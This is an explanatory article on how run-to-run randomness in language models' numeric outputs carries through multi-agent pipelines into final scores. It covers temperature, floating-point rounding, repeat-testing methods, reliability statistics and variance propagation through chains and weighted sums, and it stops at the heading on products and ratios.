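# How Run-to-Run Noise in Language-Model Numbers Carries into the Scores of Multi-Agent Systems

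## What run-to-run variance is and which scores it affects

Run-to-run variance is the variance of a score across repeated runs of one system on the same input with the same settings. Systems built on large language models have this variance because a model often gives different answers, including different numbers, when asked the same question twice. In a multi-agent system, several models with separate tasks pass their outputs to one another, and the last model or a final formula produces a score. Some of the noise in the earlier numbers carries into that score.

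How much run-to-run noise reaches a multi-agent system's score depends on each agent's own noise, which is the variance it adds when everything it reads stays the same, and on its gain, which is how far its average output moves when its input moves by one unit. It also depends on how the agents are connected. When several agents read the same noisy number, their outputs vary together, and averaging them does not remove the shared part. A threshold such as a pass mark can remove a small change or turn it into a different decision. An average over many items (questions, cases or documents) usually varies less from run to run than the score of any one item.

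Measurements on working systems support this. *QUIVER* (Nilayam and Nayak, 2026) compared repeated runs of two enterprise assistants and estimated how much one component's output changes per unit of change in an earlier component's output. In one assistant, this ratio was 9.0 from a planning model to the component that reorders search results, but only 0.34 from that component to the one that writes the answer. The ratios are based on distances between texts, lists and categories, so they do not convert into points on a score.

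No study appears to have traced numeric noise from single model calls through to a multi-agent score. Researchers have measured the sampling noise of single calls, the response to a deliberate change in an input, and the spread across complete runs, but a figure for one of these cannot be used as an estimate of another.

### How a model arrives at a number

A language model generates text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a single character; Anthropic's *Glossary* gives an average of about 3.5 English characters per token for Claude models. At each step, the model computes a raw value, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities, and the software draws one token at random according to those probabilities. The software adds that token to the text, and the model computes the next logits from the longer text.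 A different draw early in the model's reasoning can therefore lead to a different final number.

Temperature controls how much the draw favours the likeliest tokens. As Real Python explains, the software divides every logit by the temperature T before it applies softmax, so a token with logit z has the probability

p = exp(z/T) / (sum of exp(z/T) over all tokens).

Suppose the tokens "70", "75" and "60" are the only candidates and have logits of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The probability of "70" rises to 87% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 51% at a temperature of 2. A lower temperature makes the most likely number come up more often, whether or not that number is correct.

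At temperature 0, the software always picks the most likely token. Anthropic warns that identical inputs may still produce different outputs, partly because servers do not always carry out the arithmetic in the same way. According to Real Python, Anthropic's API accepts only a temperature of 1.0 for models newer than Claude Opus 4.6, so users of those models have to measure the noise they get.

Run-to-run variance can be large. In *Burn Extent and Fitzpatrick Skin Tone Assessment from Clinical Photographs*, Güler, Kraus and colleagues (2026) showed three models 153 photographs of burns, five times each in fresh conversations, and asked what percentage of the picture the burn covered. The median gap between the highest and lowest of the five answers was 25 percentage points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 19 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 5 for Claude Fable 5. One model's answers for a single photograph spanned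 65 points. In all three models, the spread grew with the size of the estimate, so noise measured on small burns would understate the noise on large ones.

### From one number to a score

An agent here is a language model with instructions for a particular task and often with tools such as web search. A multi-agent pipeline connects agents so that the output of one, which may be a number, text or both, becomes the input of another. *Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for questions about purchasing policy. One component retrieves clauses, a model drafts an answer from them, and a verifier checks the draft. The system then either returns the answer or sends it to a human reviewer. The survey covers signals of uncertainty, such as confidence values, and not the variance of scores, but the same structure applies to both. If the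 first component retrieves different clauses, every later component works from different material.

Nilayam and Nayak model this structure mathematically by treating each component as a random function, whose inputs determine a probability distribution over outputs rather than a single output. A component whose output varies when its inputs stay identical is a "noise origin". The other components only pass on variation they receive.

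The final score may come from a formula, the last agent, a test (such as whether the program runs), or a judge, which is a language model that scores another system's output. Researchers have found run-to-run variance in several of these. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) covers ten runs of each of six agent configurations on *SWE-Bench-Verified*, a set of software repair tasks graded pass or fail. The success rates varied between runs even at temperature 0.

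An average score can stay nearly the same from run to run even when many of the individual results change. In *AgentLens* (2026), five runs of one coding agent gave a mean quality index of 67.28 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 0.94. Of the 32 test points, 15 passed formal verification in every run, one failed in every run, and 16 passed in some runs and failed in others. Verification accounted for 60.5% of the variance in the index.

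*CausalOdyssey* (2026) tested a multi-agent pipeline that ranks possible rare diseases for each patient. It reran the pipeline on 624 patients, each time removing one of the agents that run after the ranking. Removing these agents could not affect the ranking, but the share of patients with the correct disease in first place still moved by as much as 2.4 percentage points, because each rerun also sampled the diagnosing agent again, at temperature 0.3. Without accounting for this resampling, a reader would conclude from the largest shift that the agent that writes the explanation harms the ranking.

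Judges also add noise. *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026) had a judge score the same saved records of agents' work three times. The standard deviation of the success rate was 0.95 percentage points for GPT-5.4's records and 0.79 for Kimi 2.6's. Across three complete reruns, it was 1.21 and 0.70. Complete reruns would normally vary more than the judge alone, so Kimi's lower figure is probably because three runs give only a very rough estimate of a standard deviation.

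### Variance, standard deviation and standard error

Suppose a pipeline scores one proposal five times and returns 68, 74, 70, 77 and 71. The mean is 72, and the scores differ from it by −4, 2, −2, 5 and −1. The squares of these differences add up to 50.

The variance is this sum divided by one less than the number of runs, which is 50/4 = 12.5. Dividing by four corrects for the fact that the mean comes from the same five scores. Some authors divide by five instead, which gives 10. Variance is in squared points, which are hard to interpret, so most people report its square root, the standard deviation (SD), which is about 3.5 points here. The SD describes how far a single run typically lands from the average.

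The standard error is the typical distance between the average of the five runs and the average over infinitely many runs. It equals the SD divided by the square root of the number of runs, which here is 3.54/√5, or about 1.6 points. More runs shrink the standard error but not the SD. With twenty runs and the same SD, the standard error would be 0.8 points, but a single run would still typically differ from the long-run average by about 3.5 points. This formula assumes that the runs are independent. If all five reused the same saved upstream output, the standard error would leave out any noise in that output.

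### Noise, item variance and bias

Five runs on one proposal don't measure how the pipeline would do on other proposals. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) illustrates this with two models that answer 100 true-or-false questions, one getting 50 right and the other 52. If neither model has any randomness, rerunning them on the same questions will always reproduce the lead of two. But the questions are a sample. Across other samples of 100 from the same source, the first model's total would vary with an SD of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5 questions, so a lead of two is weak evidence that the second model is better.

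That second source of variation is item variance, the variance between items' expected scores. Averaging repeated runs does not reduce it. Someone who cares only about one fixed set of items can ignore it, as Wang notes, but anyone making a claim about a system's general ability has to account for it.

Bias is the gap between the average over infinitely many runs and the true value. A system can be heavily biased even when its answers barely change from run to run. In the burn study, for example, Claude Fable 5 had an intraclass correlation (the share of total score variance that comes from real differences between the things scored) of 0.95 out of a possible 1. Yet a single answer missed the true burned area, which Güler and colleagues obtained by counting pixels, by 7.9 percentage points on average, and taking the mean of five answers reduced the error only to 7.7 points.

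Fable 5 tended to overestimate small burns and underestimate large ones. A straight line fitted to its estimates against the true areas had an intercept of 10.0 and a slope of 0.65, so a burn covering 10% of a picture would typically be estimated at 16.5% and one covering 60% at 49%. Because the overestimates and underestimates partly cancel, the average signed error was only 2.2 points, much less than the typical miss. The intraclass correlation could still be high because it doesn't compare the estimates with the true area, and because the burns ranged from under 2% to over 80% of the picture, a spread much larger than a five-point variation between runs.

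The expected squared error of one answer is its variance from noise plus the square of its bias. Averaging five answers cut the squared error by 7.1% for Fable 5, 19.9% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 38.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The mean of five independent answers keeps one fifth of the noise variance, so noise must have made up roughly 9%, 25% and 48% of the three models' squared error. The rest was bias, which takes reference data to correct. For example, multiplying Gemini's averaged estimates by 0.53 reduced their mean error from 17.8 points to 8.3.

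Judges can also be repeatable but biased. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, had models choose the better of two answers and presented each pair in both orders. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge they tested, with a test-retest reliability of 0.992, but it chose the answer in one position about 69% of the time. An unbiased judge would choose each position 50% of the time.

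The wording and format of a prompt can shift the results of every run in the same direction. Tian (2026), in *Human-AI rating asymmetries across evaluative dimensions in instruction-tuned open-weight language models*, asked seven models to rate "a human" and "an AI system" separately on several attributes. Three months later, on different servers, the average differences between the two ratings correlated at 0.98 with the first set. But when the models rated six things together on one scale, moral judgment and trustworthiness moved in the human's favour, which repeating one prompt would not have revealed. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) lists prompt sensitivity and disagreement between judge models separately from random instability. Run-to-run variance covers only the random instability.

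### The law of total variance

One identity underlies most calculations of how noise travels. Let Y be the final score and X the output of an earlier agent. Then

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y|X)] + Var(E[Y|X]).

E stands for an average, and the vertical bar means "with X held at a given value". The total variance of Y equals the average variance of Y with X held fixed, plus the variance of Y's average as X changes.

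The identity holds because a score's distance from the overall mean equals its distance from the average score at its value of X plus that average's distance from the overall mean. The first distance averages zero at every value of X, so the two are uncorrelated and their variances add. This does not require a linear relation between X and Y or a normal distribution.

For example, suppose an upstream agent returns 60 in half of all runs and 80 in the other half. A reviewer's scores average 65 with an SD of 3 after a 60, and 75 with an SD of 5 after an 80. The first term is the average of the reviewer's two variances, 9 and 25, which is 17. The second is the variance of its two equally likely mean scores, 65 and 75, which is 25. The total variance is 42, which gives an SD of about 6.5. An engineer who saved one upstream output and reran only the reviewer would measure a variance of 9 or 25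 instead of 42.

Wang applies the same law with the question as X. The first term is then the average run-to-run variance on a fixed question, and the second is the item variance.

### A proposal-scoring example

In an invented example, five agents score a funding proposal from 0 to 100. A researcher agent studies the proposal and passes on one number, its estimate of the proposal's merit. Three reviewer agents each read that estimate along with the proposal and return a score. A chair agent averages the three scores to produce the final score.

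| Agent | Reads | Gain | Own-noise SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | The proposal | – | 6 |
| Each of three reviewers | The proposal and the researcher's estimate | 0.5 | 4 |
| Chair | The three reviewers' scores | 1 | 2 |

A gain of 0.5 means that if the researcher's estimate rises by 10 points, each reviewer's average score rises by 5. The reviewers' SD of 4 is the spread each would show if the estimate were held fixed, and this noise is independent between reviewers. Noise in the estimate is upstream of all three reviewers and shared by them, so a high estimate raises all their scores together. Because the chair is a language model, its output equals the mean of the three scores only on average, and varies around it with an SD of 2. With these figures, the final score has an SD of about 4.3 points, less than the researcher's 6 but more than the 4 that each reviewer adds.

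## Measuring the noise in one agent's number

The proposal example assumes the researcher agent has an own-noise SD of 6. For a real agent, an engineer has to measure this SD by calling the agent repeatedly on saved inputs.

### The repeat test

The test has four steps:

1. Save the agent's complete input for many items, preferably from real runs of the pipeline. The input includes the agent's instructions, every hand-off from upstream agents, and the results of searches and other tools.
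2. Use the same model version, temperature and other settings as the pipeline. Turn off response caching, which would return a stored answer instead of a new one.
3. Call the agent several times on each saved input, in a fresh conversation each time.
4. Save the full reply to every call and the number that the software extracts from it. Log refusals and replies without a readable number as separate outcomes.

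The test needs many items because some are much noisier than others and because more items make the estimate more precise. If the noise is normally distributed and equally large on every item, the typical relative error of the estimated SD is about 1/√(2N(K − 1)) for N items and K calls per item. The error is about 35% for five calls on one item, and about 5% for three calls on each of 100 items. Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, tried up to ten runs of the judges they studied, found that the extra runs had no significant effect on the measured reliability, and settled on three.

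The spread between repeated runs depends on which inputs the engineer holds fixed. In *CFOs Meet LLMs*, Graham, Harvey and Jha (2026) had GPT-5.4 play the chief financial officer of a particular company and rate its optimism about the US economy from 0 to 100, three times for each of 6,075 real survey responses. Each call could search the web, so the spread between the three answers may include differences in search results. All three prompts listed the same earlier forecasts by the model for that person, so the spread excludes any noise passed on from those forecasts.

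The model itself can change during a test. Graham and colleagues warn that a provider can switch the version behind a name like "GPT-5.4" without notice. If that happens mid-test, the measured noise will include any shift in scores caused by the switch. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) suggests that the shift could be large. In that study, 12 models scored 977 Portuguese student essays from 0 to 1,000, three times each, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 133 points lower on average than Sonnet 4.5. To detect silent changes, Sunkavalli also had every model score a fixed set of 12 essays at the start, middle and end of the data collection.

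A test needs a rule for failed calls before it starts. *Enhancing Rating Prediction with Off-the-Shelf LLMs Using In-Context User Reviews* (Ryu and Yanaka, 2025) excluded replies without a valid score, which made up at most 2.8% of the replies for any model and dataset. If failures happen mostly on difficult items, excluding them makes an agent look steadier than it is. In a pipeline, a missing number may also trigger a retry or a default value, which can change the final score. Numbers outside the allowed scale need a rule too. Sunkavalli's rubric allowed only multiples of 40 for each part of the essay score, so the software moved a reply of 100 to an allowed value and kept a record of the original.

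### Why the number varies, even at temperature 0

At temperatures above 0, the random draw of each token is one source of noise. To estimate its share, Sunkavalli repeated part of the essay test at temperature 0 with 11 of the models. The temperature setting accounted for 38% to 100% of the variance between repeated scores at temperature 0.7, depending on the model. One model gave the same scores every time at temperature 0. Temperature had little effect on the average scores, which changed by at most 9 points out of 1,000.

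The variation that remains at temperature 0 comes largely from rounding. Many systems run language models in BF16, a 16-bit number format that stores only two or three significant decimal digits. The hardware rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the result. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1.0. The next number above 1.0 in BF16 is about 1.0078. If the hardware adds the two small numbers first, their sum of 0.0043 is just large enough to round the total up to 1.0078. If it adds them to 1.0 one at a time, the total rounds back to 1.0 each time.

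A graphics processor splits long sums among many parallel threads. The order of the additions depends on the type and number of processors and on the batch size, the number of requests the server handles together. Hosted services put different users' requests into one batch, so the same prompt can be in a different batch on each call. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), following an analysis by the company Thinking Machines Lab, attributes much of the variation users see at temperature 0 to this cause. It also cites experiments in which accuracy changed by double-digit percentages between repeated runs at temperature 0.

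Most rounding differences have no effect on the text. In *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026) changed the numerical input of two models in tiny steps. Most steps left the model's internal output exactly the same, but a few made it jump. These jumps matter most when the two most likely tokens are nearly tied. At one such near-tie, about 16% of neighbouring points on a grid of tiny changes had different top tokens. Because these changes were deliberate, the 16% is not an estimate of how often repeated calls would differ.

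In one pair of answers that Yuan and colleagues compared, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% under one configuration. Under another, "have" was slightly more likely, at 46.65% to 46.64%, and the two answers diverged from that word onward.

The same researchers measured the effect on accuracy by running four models at temperature 0 (greedy decoding) under 12 configurations, which combined two types of processor, two numbers of processors and three batch sizes. Accuracy varied most for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B in BF16 on AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems. Its SD across the configurations was 9.15 percentage points, or nearly three problems. The "up to 9% variation" in the paper's abstract is this SD, so the gap between the best and worst configurations was larger. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's SD was 1.04 points. In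 FP32, a more precise 32-bit format that takes twice the memory, the SD was 0 on AIME'24 and 0.12 on MATH500.

These figures come from deliberately changing the hardware and batch size. Repeated calls to one server with a fixed batch size could vary less. The model also reasons at length before it answers, so a rounding difference has many chances to change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. On the same problems in BF16, the two models without long reasoning had SDs below 2 points.

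For longer procedures, temperature 0 may not reduce the noise at all. In *ReasonBENCH*, Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025) ran each configuration 30 times and compared temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7 for three reasoning strategies on three benchmarks. The middle half of the scores spread about as widely at 0 as at 0.7, and in several cases more widely. The researchers list batching, other features of the provider's servers, and the strategies' own random choices as possible causes, but did not test them separately.

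This seems to contradict the essay result, where lowering the temperature removed at least 38% of the noise. The results probably differ because the procedures differ in length. Sunkavalli's models returned a few scores in at most 100 tokens, whereas many of the strategies in *ReasonBENCH* call a model repeatedly and build on its earlier replies. *ReasonBENCH* also measured the spread of whole benchmark runs rather than single numbers. An engineer should therefore measure an agent's noise at temperature 0 before assuming it is zero.

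### What to calculate

Suppose an engineer calls the researcher agent three times on each of four proposals:

| Proposal | Three estimates | Mean | SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40, 50, 60 | 50 | 10 |
| B | 55, 60, 65 | 60 | 5 |
| C | 65, 70, 75 | 70 | 5 |
| D | 80, 80, 80 | 80 | 0 |

The SD per item shows which items have the noisiest estimates. Here, items with higher estimates have lower SDs, the opposite of the pattern in the burn study.

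When each item gets the same number of calls, the pooled SD across items is the square root of the average variance, √((100 + 25 + 25 + 0)/4) = √37.5, or about 6.1 points. The plain average of the four SDs is only 5. Calculating how noise carries through a pipeline requires the pooled SD, because variances add and SDs do not. In Graham and colleagues' forecasts, the average SD was 2.22 points, but their other statistics imply a pooled SD of about 3.4. Using 2.22 would understate the noise variance by more than half.

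The exact-repeat rate is the share of items on which every call returned the same number. Here it is one in four. The rate is easy to understand but depends on the number of calls, since ten calls are less likely to all match than three. The share of matching pairs of calls avoids this problem.

For repeated calls, the intraclass correlation (ICC) is

ICC = (variance between items) / (variance between items + noise variance).

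The variance of the four means is 166.7. Each mean averages three calls, so it still contains a third of the noise variance. Subtracting that third gives an estimated variance between items of 166.7 − 37.5/3 = 154.2. The ICC for a single call is 154.2/(154.2 + 37.5), or 0.80. Averaging several calls raises the ICC. For Graham and colleagues' forecasts, it was 0.958 for one call and 0.985 for the mean of three.

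Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance).

For numbers, the observed disagreement is the average squared difference between two estimates for the same proposal, which is 75 in the example. The expected disagreement is the average squared difference between any two of the 12 estimates, whichever proposals they belong to, which is 327. Alpha is 1 − 75/327, or 0.77. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Many researchers treat 0.8 as the threshold for good agreement.

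Alpha also works for labels and ordered categories, with a different distance measure for each. For labels, the correction for chance matters a lot. Haldar and Hockenmaier give the example of two raters who each use one of two labels 95% of the time. If they chose at random at that rate, they would still agree on 90.5% of items, so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance.

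### Why the ICC can look high

Widely differing items raise the ICC, as in the burn study. If the four proposals had means of 60, 65, 70 and 75, with the same deviations around each mean, the pooled SD would still be 6.1, but the ICC would fall from 0.80 to 0.44. Alpha depends on the spread of the items in the same way.

Graham and colleagues' survey responses cover 2002 to 2025, a period with booms and recessions, and the forecasts have an SD of about 16 points. Within a typical quarter, the SD is only 12.3 points, so the same agent with the same noise would have an ICC of about 0.93 instead of 0.958. Only the within-quarter SD applies to ranking companies at one point in time.

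In an extreme case from human marking, five people marked the same short physics essays out of 100 (Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues, 2026, *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*). Two markers differed by only 6.84 marks on average, but the ICC was 0.035 because almost all the marks lay in a narrow range, with an SD of 6.1. Two marks drawn at random from a normal distribution with that SD would differ by about 6.9 on average, so the markers agreed hardly more than chance. The study compared different markers, not repeated marks from one marker, but the arithmetic is the same.

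An ICC therefore helps judge whether an agent's scores can distinguish a particular set of items, but it cannot replace the pooled SD when calculating how noise propagates. A reader who has only the ICC and the total variance of single scores can calculate the noise variance as (1 − ICC) × total variance.

### Round numbers, coarse scales and rare jumps

Language models often favour certain numbers. Ryu and Yanaka asked models to predict how a user would rate a film from 1 to 10, and one model's predictions clustered heavily at 6 and 7. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that 81% of GPT-4.1-mini's scores on a scale from 0 to 10 were either 0 or 10, compared with 39% for Claude Haiku 4.5. A score at the end of a scale can move in only one direction, which tends to lower its SD.

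A coarse scale can hide noise on some items and magnify it on others. Suppose an agent's estimate varies with an SD of 1 before it is rounded to the nearest 5. If the estimates centre on 70, about 99% of calls return exactly 70 and the agent looks almost noiseless. If they centre on 72.5, half the calls return 70 and half return 75, so the SD is 2.5. A test with only a few items could therefore understate or overstate the agent's noise.

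Rare jumps are easy to miss in a short test, and the SD doesn't distinguish them from small, frequent changes. An agent that returns 70 in 96% of calls and 85 in the other 4% has an SD of 2.9, close to the SD of 3 for an agent that alternates between 67 and 73. Only the first agent would ever cross a pass mark of 80. Five calls to it would all return 70 about 82% of the time, so most five-call tests on that item would find no noise.

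Schreiber and Goldstein's results show how an average can hide such jumps. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 100 text completions three times at temperature 0, and 94 of them got the same score in all three runs. The SD per item averaged only 0.09 points. But the 94 unchanged items each had an SD of zero, so the other six must have averaged about 1.5 points on a ten-point scale. If two of an item's three scores were equal, an SD of 1.5 would mean the third differed from them by about 2.6 points.

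A histogram of all the numbers will show any clustering, and a plot of each item's SD against its mean will show whether the noise depends on the level of the score. The engineer should also record the largest gap between calls on each item and how often a call lands far from that item's median.

### Why published results differ so much

Published figures for repeated ratings range from poor to nearly perfect agreement. In the following studies, a model rated each item three times:

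| Study | What the model returned | Repeatability |
|---|---|---|
| Haldar and Hockenmaier | Which of two chatbot conversations is better, or a tie | Alpha of 0.265, 0.507 and 0.563 for three models |
| Sunkavalli | Essay score from 0 to 1,000 | Dependability of at least 0.80 from one call for nine of 12 models |
| Graham and colleagues | Optimism from 0 to 100 | ICC of 0.958 |
| Schreiber and Goldstein | Alignment score from 0 to 10 | ICC of 0.977 |

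Dependability, a statistic related to the ICC, estimates how well a score would be reproduced if the same model rated the item again. Graham and colleagues' ICC means about 96% of the variance came from differences between survey responses and about 4% from repeated calls.

The task explains part of the range. Haldar and Hockenmaier's lowest figures come from MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn conversations. When two conversations are about equally good, a small change in the model's reasoning can reverse the verdict. The same three models gave more repeatable answers on SummaC, where they decided whether a summary was consistent with its source article. Alpha on SummaC was 0.326 for Llama 3.1 70B, 0.628 for a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1 and 0.788 for Qwen3 32B.

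Alpha also varied by model. Qwen's was more than twice Llama's on both benchmarks, but Qwen still gave the same verdict in all three runs for only 61.3% of the MT-Bench cases.

Verdicts with only three possible values also can't differ by a small amount. If an optimism forecast moves from 56 to 58, the ICC hardly changes, but a verdict that switches from one conversation to the other is a disagreement across the whole scale. So comparing an alpha of 0.56 for verdicts with an ICC of 0.96 for forecasts doesn't show how much noisier one agent is than the other.

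The inputs and the choice of items made two of the tests easier. Graham and colleagues' prompt included up to 12 of the person's past answers and told the model to treat them as a strong guide, which probably kept the three forecasts close together. Schreiber and Goldstein chose their 100 completions in roughly equal numbers from low, middle and high scores, which widened the spread between items and so raised the ICC. They also used temperature 0, and when they raised it to 0.3, the scores moved by 0.21 points on average.

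As a share of the scale, the noise in two of the studies is more similar than their reported statistics suggest. Sunkavalli's variance between repeated scores was 1,877 squared points, which gives a pooled SD of 43 points, or 4.3% of the scale. Graham and colleagues' forecasts had a pooled SD of about 3.4 points, or 3.4% of the scale. But the studies differ in task, model, scale and settings, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of each, and none of their figures can replace a repeat test of another agent.

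### Reasoning before the number

Many agents write an analysis before they give a number. Ryu and Yanaka tested whether this helps with rating prediction, using three versions of a prompt. The first gave the model a user's past ratings, and the second added the user's past reviews. The third also had the model write the review it expected from the user before predicting the score. They ran five open models six times with each version. The average SD per item tended to rise when they added the past reviews, and again when the model wrote the expected review.

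A longer text involves more random draws, which may explain the second rise. But writing a review also made some models use more of the scale instead of returning 6 or 7 for most films, so part of the increase may be noise that this clustering had hidden. Despite the extra noise, the correlation between predictions and users' real ratings rose in 15 of 24 combinations of model and dataset.

The sampling settings differed between model families, with the Llama models at a temperature of 0.01, so we cannot tell from the results which models are noisiest or how large the increase would be under equal settings. In *ReasonBENCH*, changing the reasoning effort of three models did not measurably change the variance of their benchmark scores, so more reasoning does not always mean more noise. The direct check for an agent in a pipeline is to run the repeat test on the same saved inputs at the same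 temperature, once with the written analysis and once without.

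## Calculating how noise passes through chains and averages

An engineer who knows each agent's own noise and gain can calculate the SD of the final score and how much of the variance comes from each agent.

### One agent reading another's number

Suppose an agent reads a number X and returns a number Y, and its average output follows the straight line a + gX. The slope g is the gain. Adding the constant a leaves the variance unchanged, and multiplying X by g multiplies its variance by g², so the average output has a variance of g²Var(X). Individual outputs also vary around the line with the agent's own noise, s². By the law of total variance, the two parts add up:

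Var(Y) = g²Var(X) + s².

In the earlier example of that law, the reviewer's average score rose by 10 points when the upstream number rose by 20, a gain of 0.5. With an upstream variance of 100 and an average variance of 17 from the reviewer's own noise, the rule gives a total variance of 0.5² × 100 + 17 = 42, the same as before.

The rule is exact if the average output follows a straight line over all the values of X that occur in practice. An agent's own noise can depend on X, as that reviewer's did, as long as s² is the average of the noise variance over those values.

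If the average output follows a curve, g is the slope at X's usual value, and the rule is an approximation that works when the curve is nearly straight over the range of the noise in X. Suppose an agent checks an estimated cost of x thousand dollars against a budget of 70, and its average score is 100 − 0.1(x − 70)². The estimates average 70 with an SD of 6. The slope at 70 is zero, so by the rule none of the noise reaches the score. But every estimate above or below 70 lowers the score. If the estimates are normally distributed, their noise adds a variance of 25.9 (an SD of 5.1 points) to the score and lowers its average by 3.6 points. Upstream noise can therefore cause bias as well as variance. At a cut-off such as a pass mark, the average output can change so steeply that the linear rule fails.

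JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), a guide to measurement uncertainty from a joint committee of international standards bodies, gives the general formula for a result y calculated from N independent inputs:

Var(y) ≈ c₁²Var(x₁) + c₂²Var(x₂) + … + c_N²Var(x_N).

Each c is a partial derivative, the rate at which y changes with one input while the others stay fixed. The guide calls it a sensitivity coefficient, and it plays the same role as the gain. The formula approximates the function with a straight line, so the guide adds further terms for strongly curved functions. For one normally distributed input, the extra variance is [½(f″)² + f′f‴]Var(x)², where the primes mark derivatives. In the cost example this gives ½ × 0.2² × 36² = 25.9.

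The guide's formula applies to a fixed function, which always returns the same result for the same inputs. For a language model, the engineer can treat the agent's own noise as one more input, with a coefficient of 1.

The gain may depend on how noisy the inputs are. *ValueFlow* (2026) tested how strongly agents running on Qwen3-8B respond to the values that other agents express. When the earlier agents had different background prompts rather than identical ones, their answers varied more but had about the same average position, and the agents that read them were more easily influenced. This variation was between the answers one agent read, not between runs, but the result suggests that a gain measured on very uniform inputs could be too low for noisier ones.

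### Chains of agents

In a chain, each agent reads the previous agent's number, so the rule applies again at every step. If V_n is the variance after n agents,

V_n = g²V_(n−1) + s².

When the first agent reads a fixed input, V_1 is s², and the variance after n agents is s²(1 + g² + g⁴ + …), with n terms in the brackets. The table shows the SD when each agent's own noise has an SD of 4 points.

| Gain | 1 agent | 2 agents | 5 agents | 10 agents |
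|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.0 | 4.5 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 5.7 | 8.9 | 12.6 |
| 1.2 | 4.0 | 6.2 | 13.7 | 36.8 |

With a gain below 1, the SD levels off at s/√(1 − g²), which is 4.6 here, as the chain gets longer. With a gain of 1, every agent adds the same variance, so the SD grows with the square root of the number of agents. *Enhancing Table Reasoning with Deterministic Table-State Rewards* (2026) uses the law of total variance to prove a related result for an agent that works in steps. If a step leaves the expected loss unchanged, the variance of the loss cannot fall. The proof doesn't show how often real agents meet that condition.

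With a gain above 1, the noise grows exponentially until the ends of the scale limit it. A normal distribution with an SD of 37, centred on 50, would put more than one score in six outside a scale from 0 to 100. A real chain on that scale could not keep a gain of 1.2 up to the ends, so the SD of 37 indicates that the noise will get very large but is not a realistic forecast of its size.

The gain also determines how much each agent's noise contributes to the final variance. With ten agents and a gain of 0.5, the last agent contributes 75% and the first almost nothing. With a gain of 1, each contributes 10%. With a gain of 1.2, the first agent contributes 31% and the last only 1%, although a repeat test would give the same SD of 4 for both. A low gain isn't always desirable, because it also shrinks any real differences between items that the upstream number reflects.

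If the gains differ, the engineer multiplies each agent's own-noise variance by the square of the product of all later gains, then adds the results. Nilayam and Nayak also multiply sensitivities along a path. In the enterprise assistant with ratios of 9.0 and 0.34, the product is about 3.1, so the two links amplify a change overall even though the second one shrinks it. Nilayam and Nayak advise remeasuring the ratios after any large configuration change, because the values hold only near the conditions in which they were measured.

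Parks and Alharthi (2026), in *Predictive Maps of Multi-Agent Reasoning*, apply the same recursion to language models that pass a number along a chain. They assume a gain of at most 1, so the error variance after t agents is at most t times the noise variance of one agent. This assumption holds only roughly in their experiment, where each agent multiplies the number by 1.25 or 0.75 depending on a label. They also consider the total error over all steps. The typical error at step t grows with √t, so the total grows with the number of steps to the power 1.5, and doubling the length of the chain multiplies it by about 2.8.

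The recursion needs a correction when an agent reads more than the latest number. If noise reaches an agent by several routes, the correct calculation adds the gains of all the routes before squaring. Suppose agent A returns an estimate with an SD of 6, agent B reads it with a gain of 0.8, and agent C reads both numbers with a gain of 0.5 on each. A's noise reaches C directly and through B. If A's estimate rises by one point, C's average output rises by 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.9 points, so A's noise adds 0.9² × 36 = 29.2 to C's variance. Squaring the two gains separately would give (0.5² + 0.4²) × 36 = 14.8, about half the correct figure.

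### Weighted scores

Many pipelines calculate the final score as a weighted sum of several agents' numbers. The score's variance depends on the covariance between each pair of numbers, which is the average product of their deviations from their means. The covariance is positive if both numbers tend to be high in the same runs. Dividing it by the two SDs gives the correlation, which lies between −1 and 1.

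For two numbers with weights w₁ and w₂, the variance of the weighted sum is

w₁²Var(X₁) + w₂²Var(X₂) + 2w₁w₂Cov(X₁, X₂).

With more numbers, there is one variance term for each number and one covariance term for each pair. The compact notation is w′Σw, where w is the list of weights and Σ is a table with the variances on its diagonal and the covariances elsewhere.

Suppose a score gives 50% weight to quality, 30% to feasibility and 20% to value for money, and the three agents' numbers have SDs of 4, 6 and 10. If their noise is independent, the variance of the score is 4 + 3.24 + 4 = 11.24, so its SD is 3.4 points. Value for money has the smallest weight but adds as much variance as quality because its number is noisier. If the noise in each pair of numbers has a correlation of 0.5, the covariance terms add another 11.2 to the variance and the SD rises to 4.7.

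An example in the guide to measurement uncertainty shows how much a shared source of error can matter. A laboratory calibrates ten 1,000-ohm resistors against one reference resistor, whose value is uncertain by 0.1 ohms, and connects them in series. Any error in the reference affects all ten in the same direction, so the uncertainties add up to 10 × 0.1 = 1 ohm. Treating them as independent would understate the total as √10 × 0.1 = 0.32 ohms.

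Shared noise raises the SD of a sum but lowers the SD of a difference, such as estimated benefits minus estimated costs, because one of the weights in a difference is negative. If two numbers each have an SD of 4 and their correlation is 0.5, their sum has an SD of 6.9 and their difference has an SD of 4.0. With independent noise, both would have an SD of 5.7.

When the last agent is a language model instead of a formula, its gain on each input replaces that input's weight, and its own noise adds to the total.

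### Products and ratios

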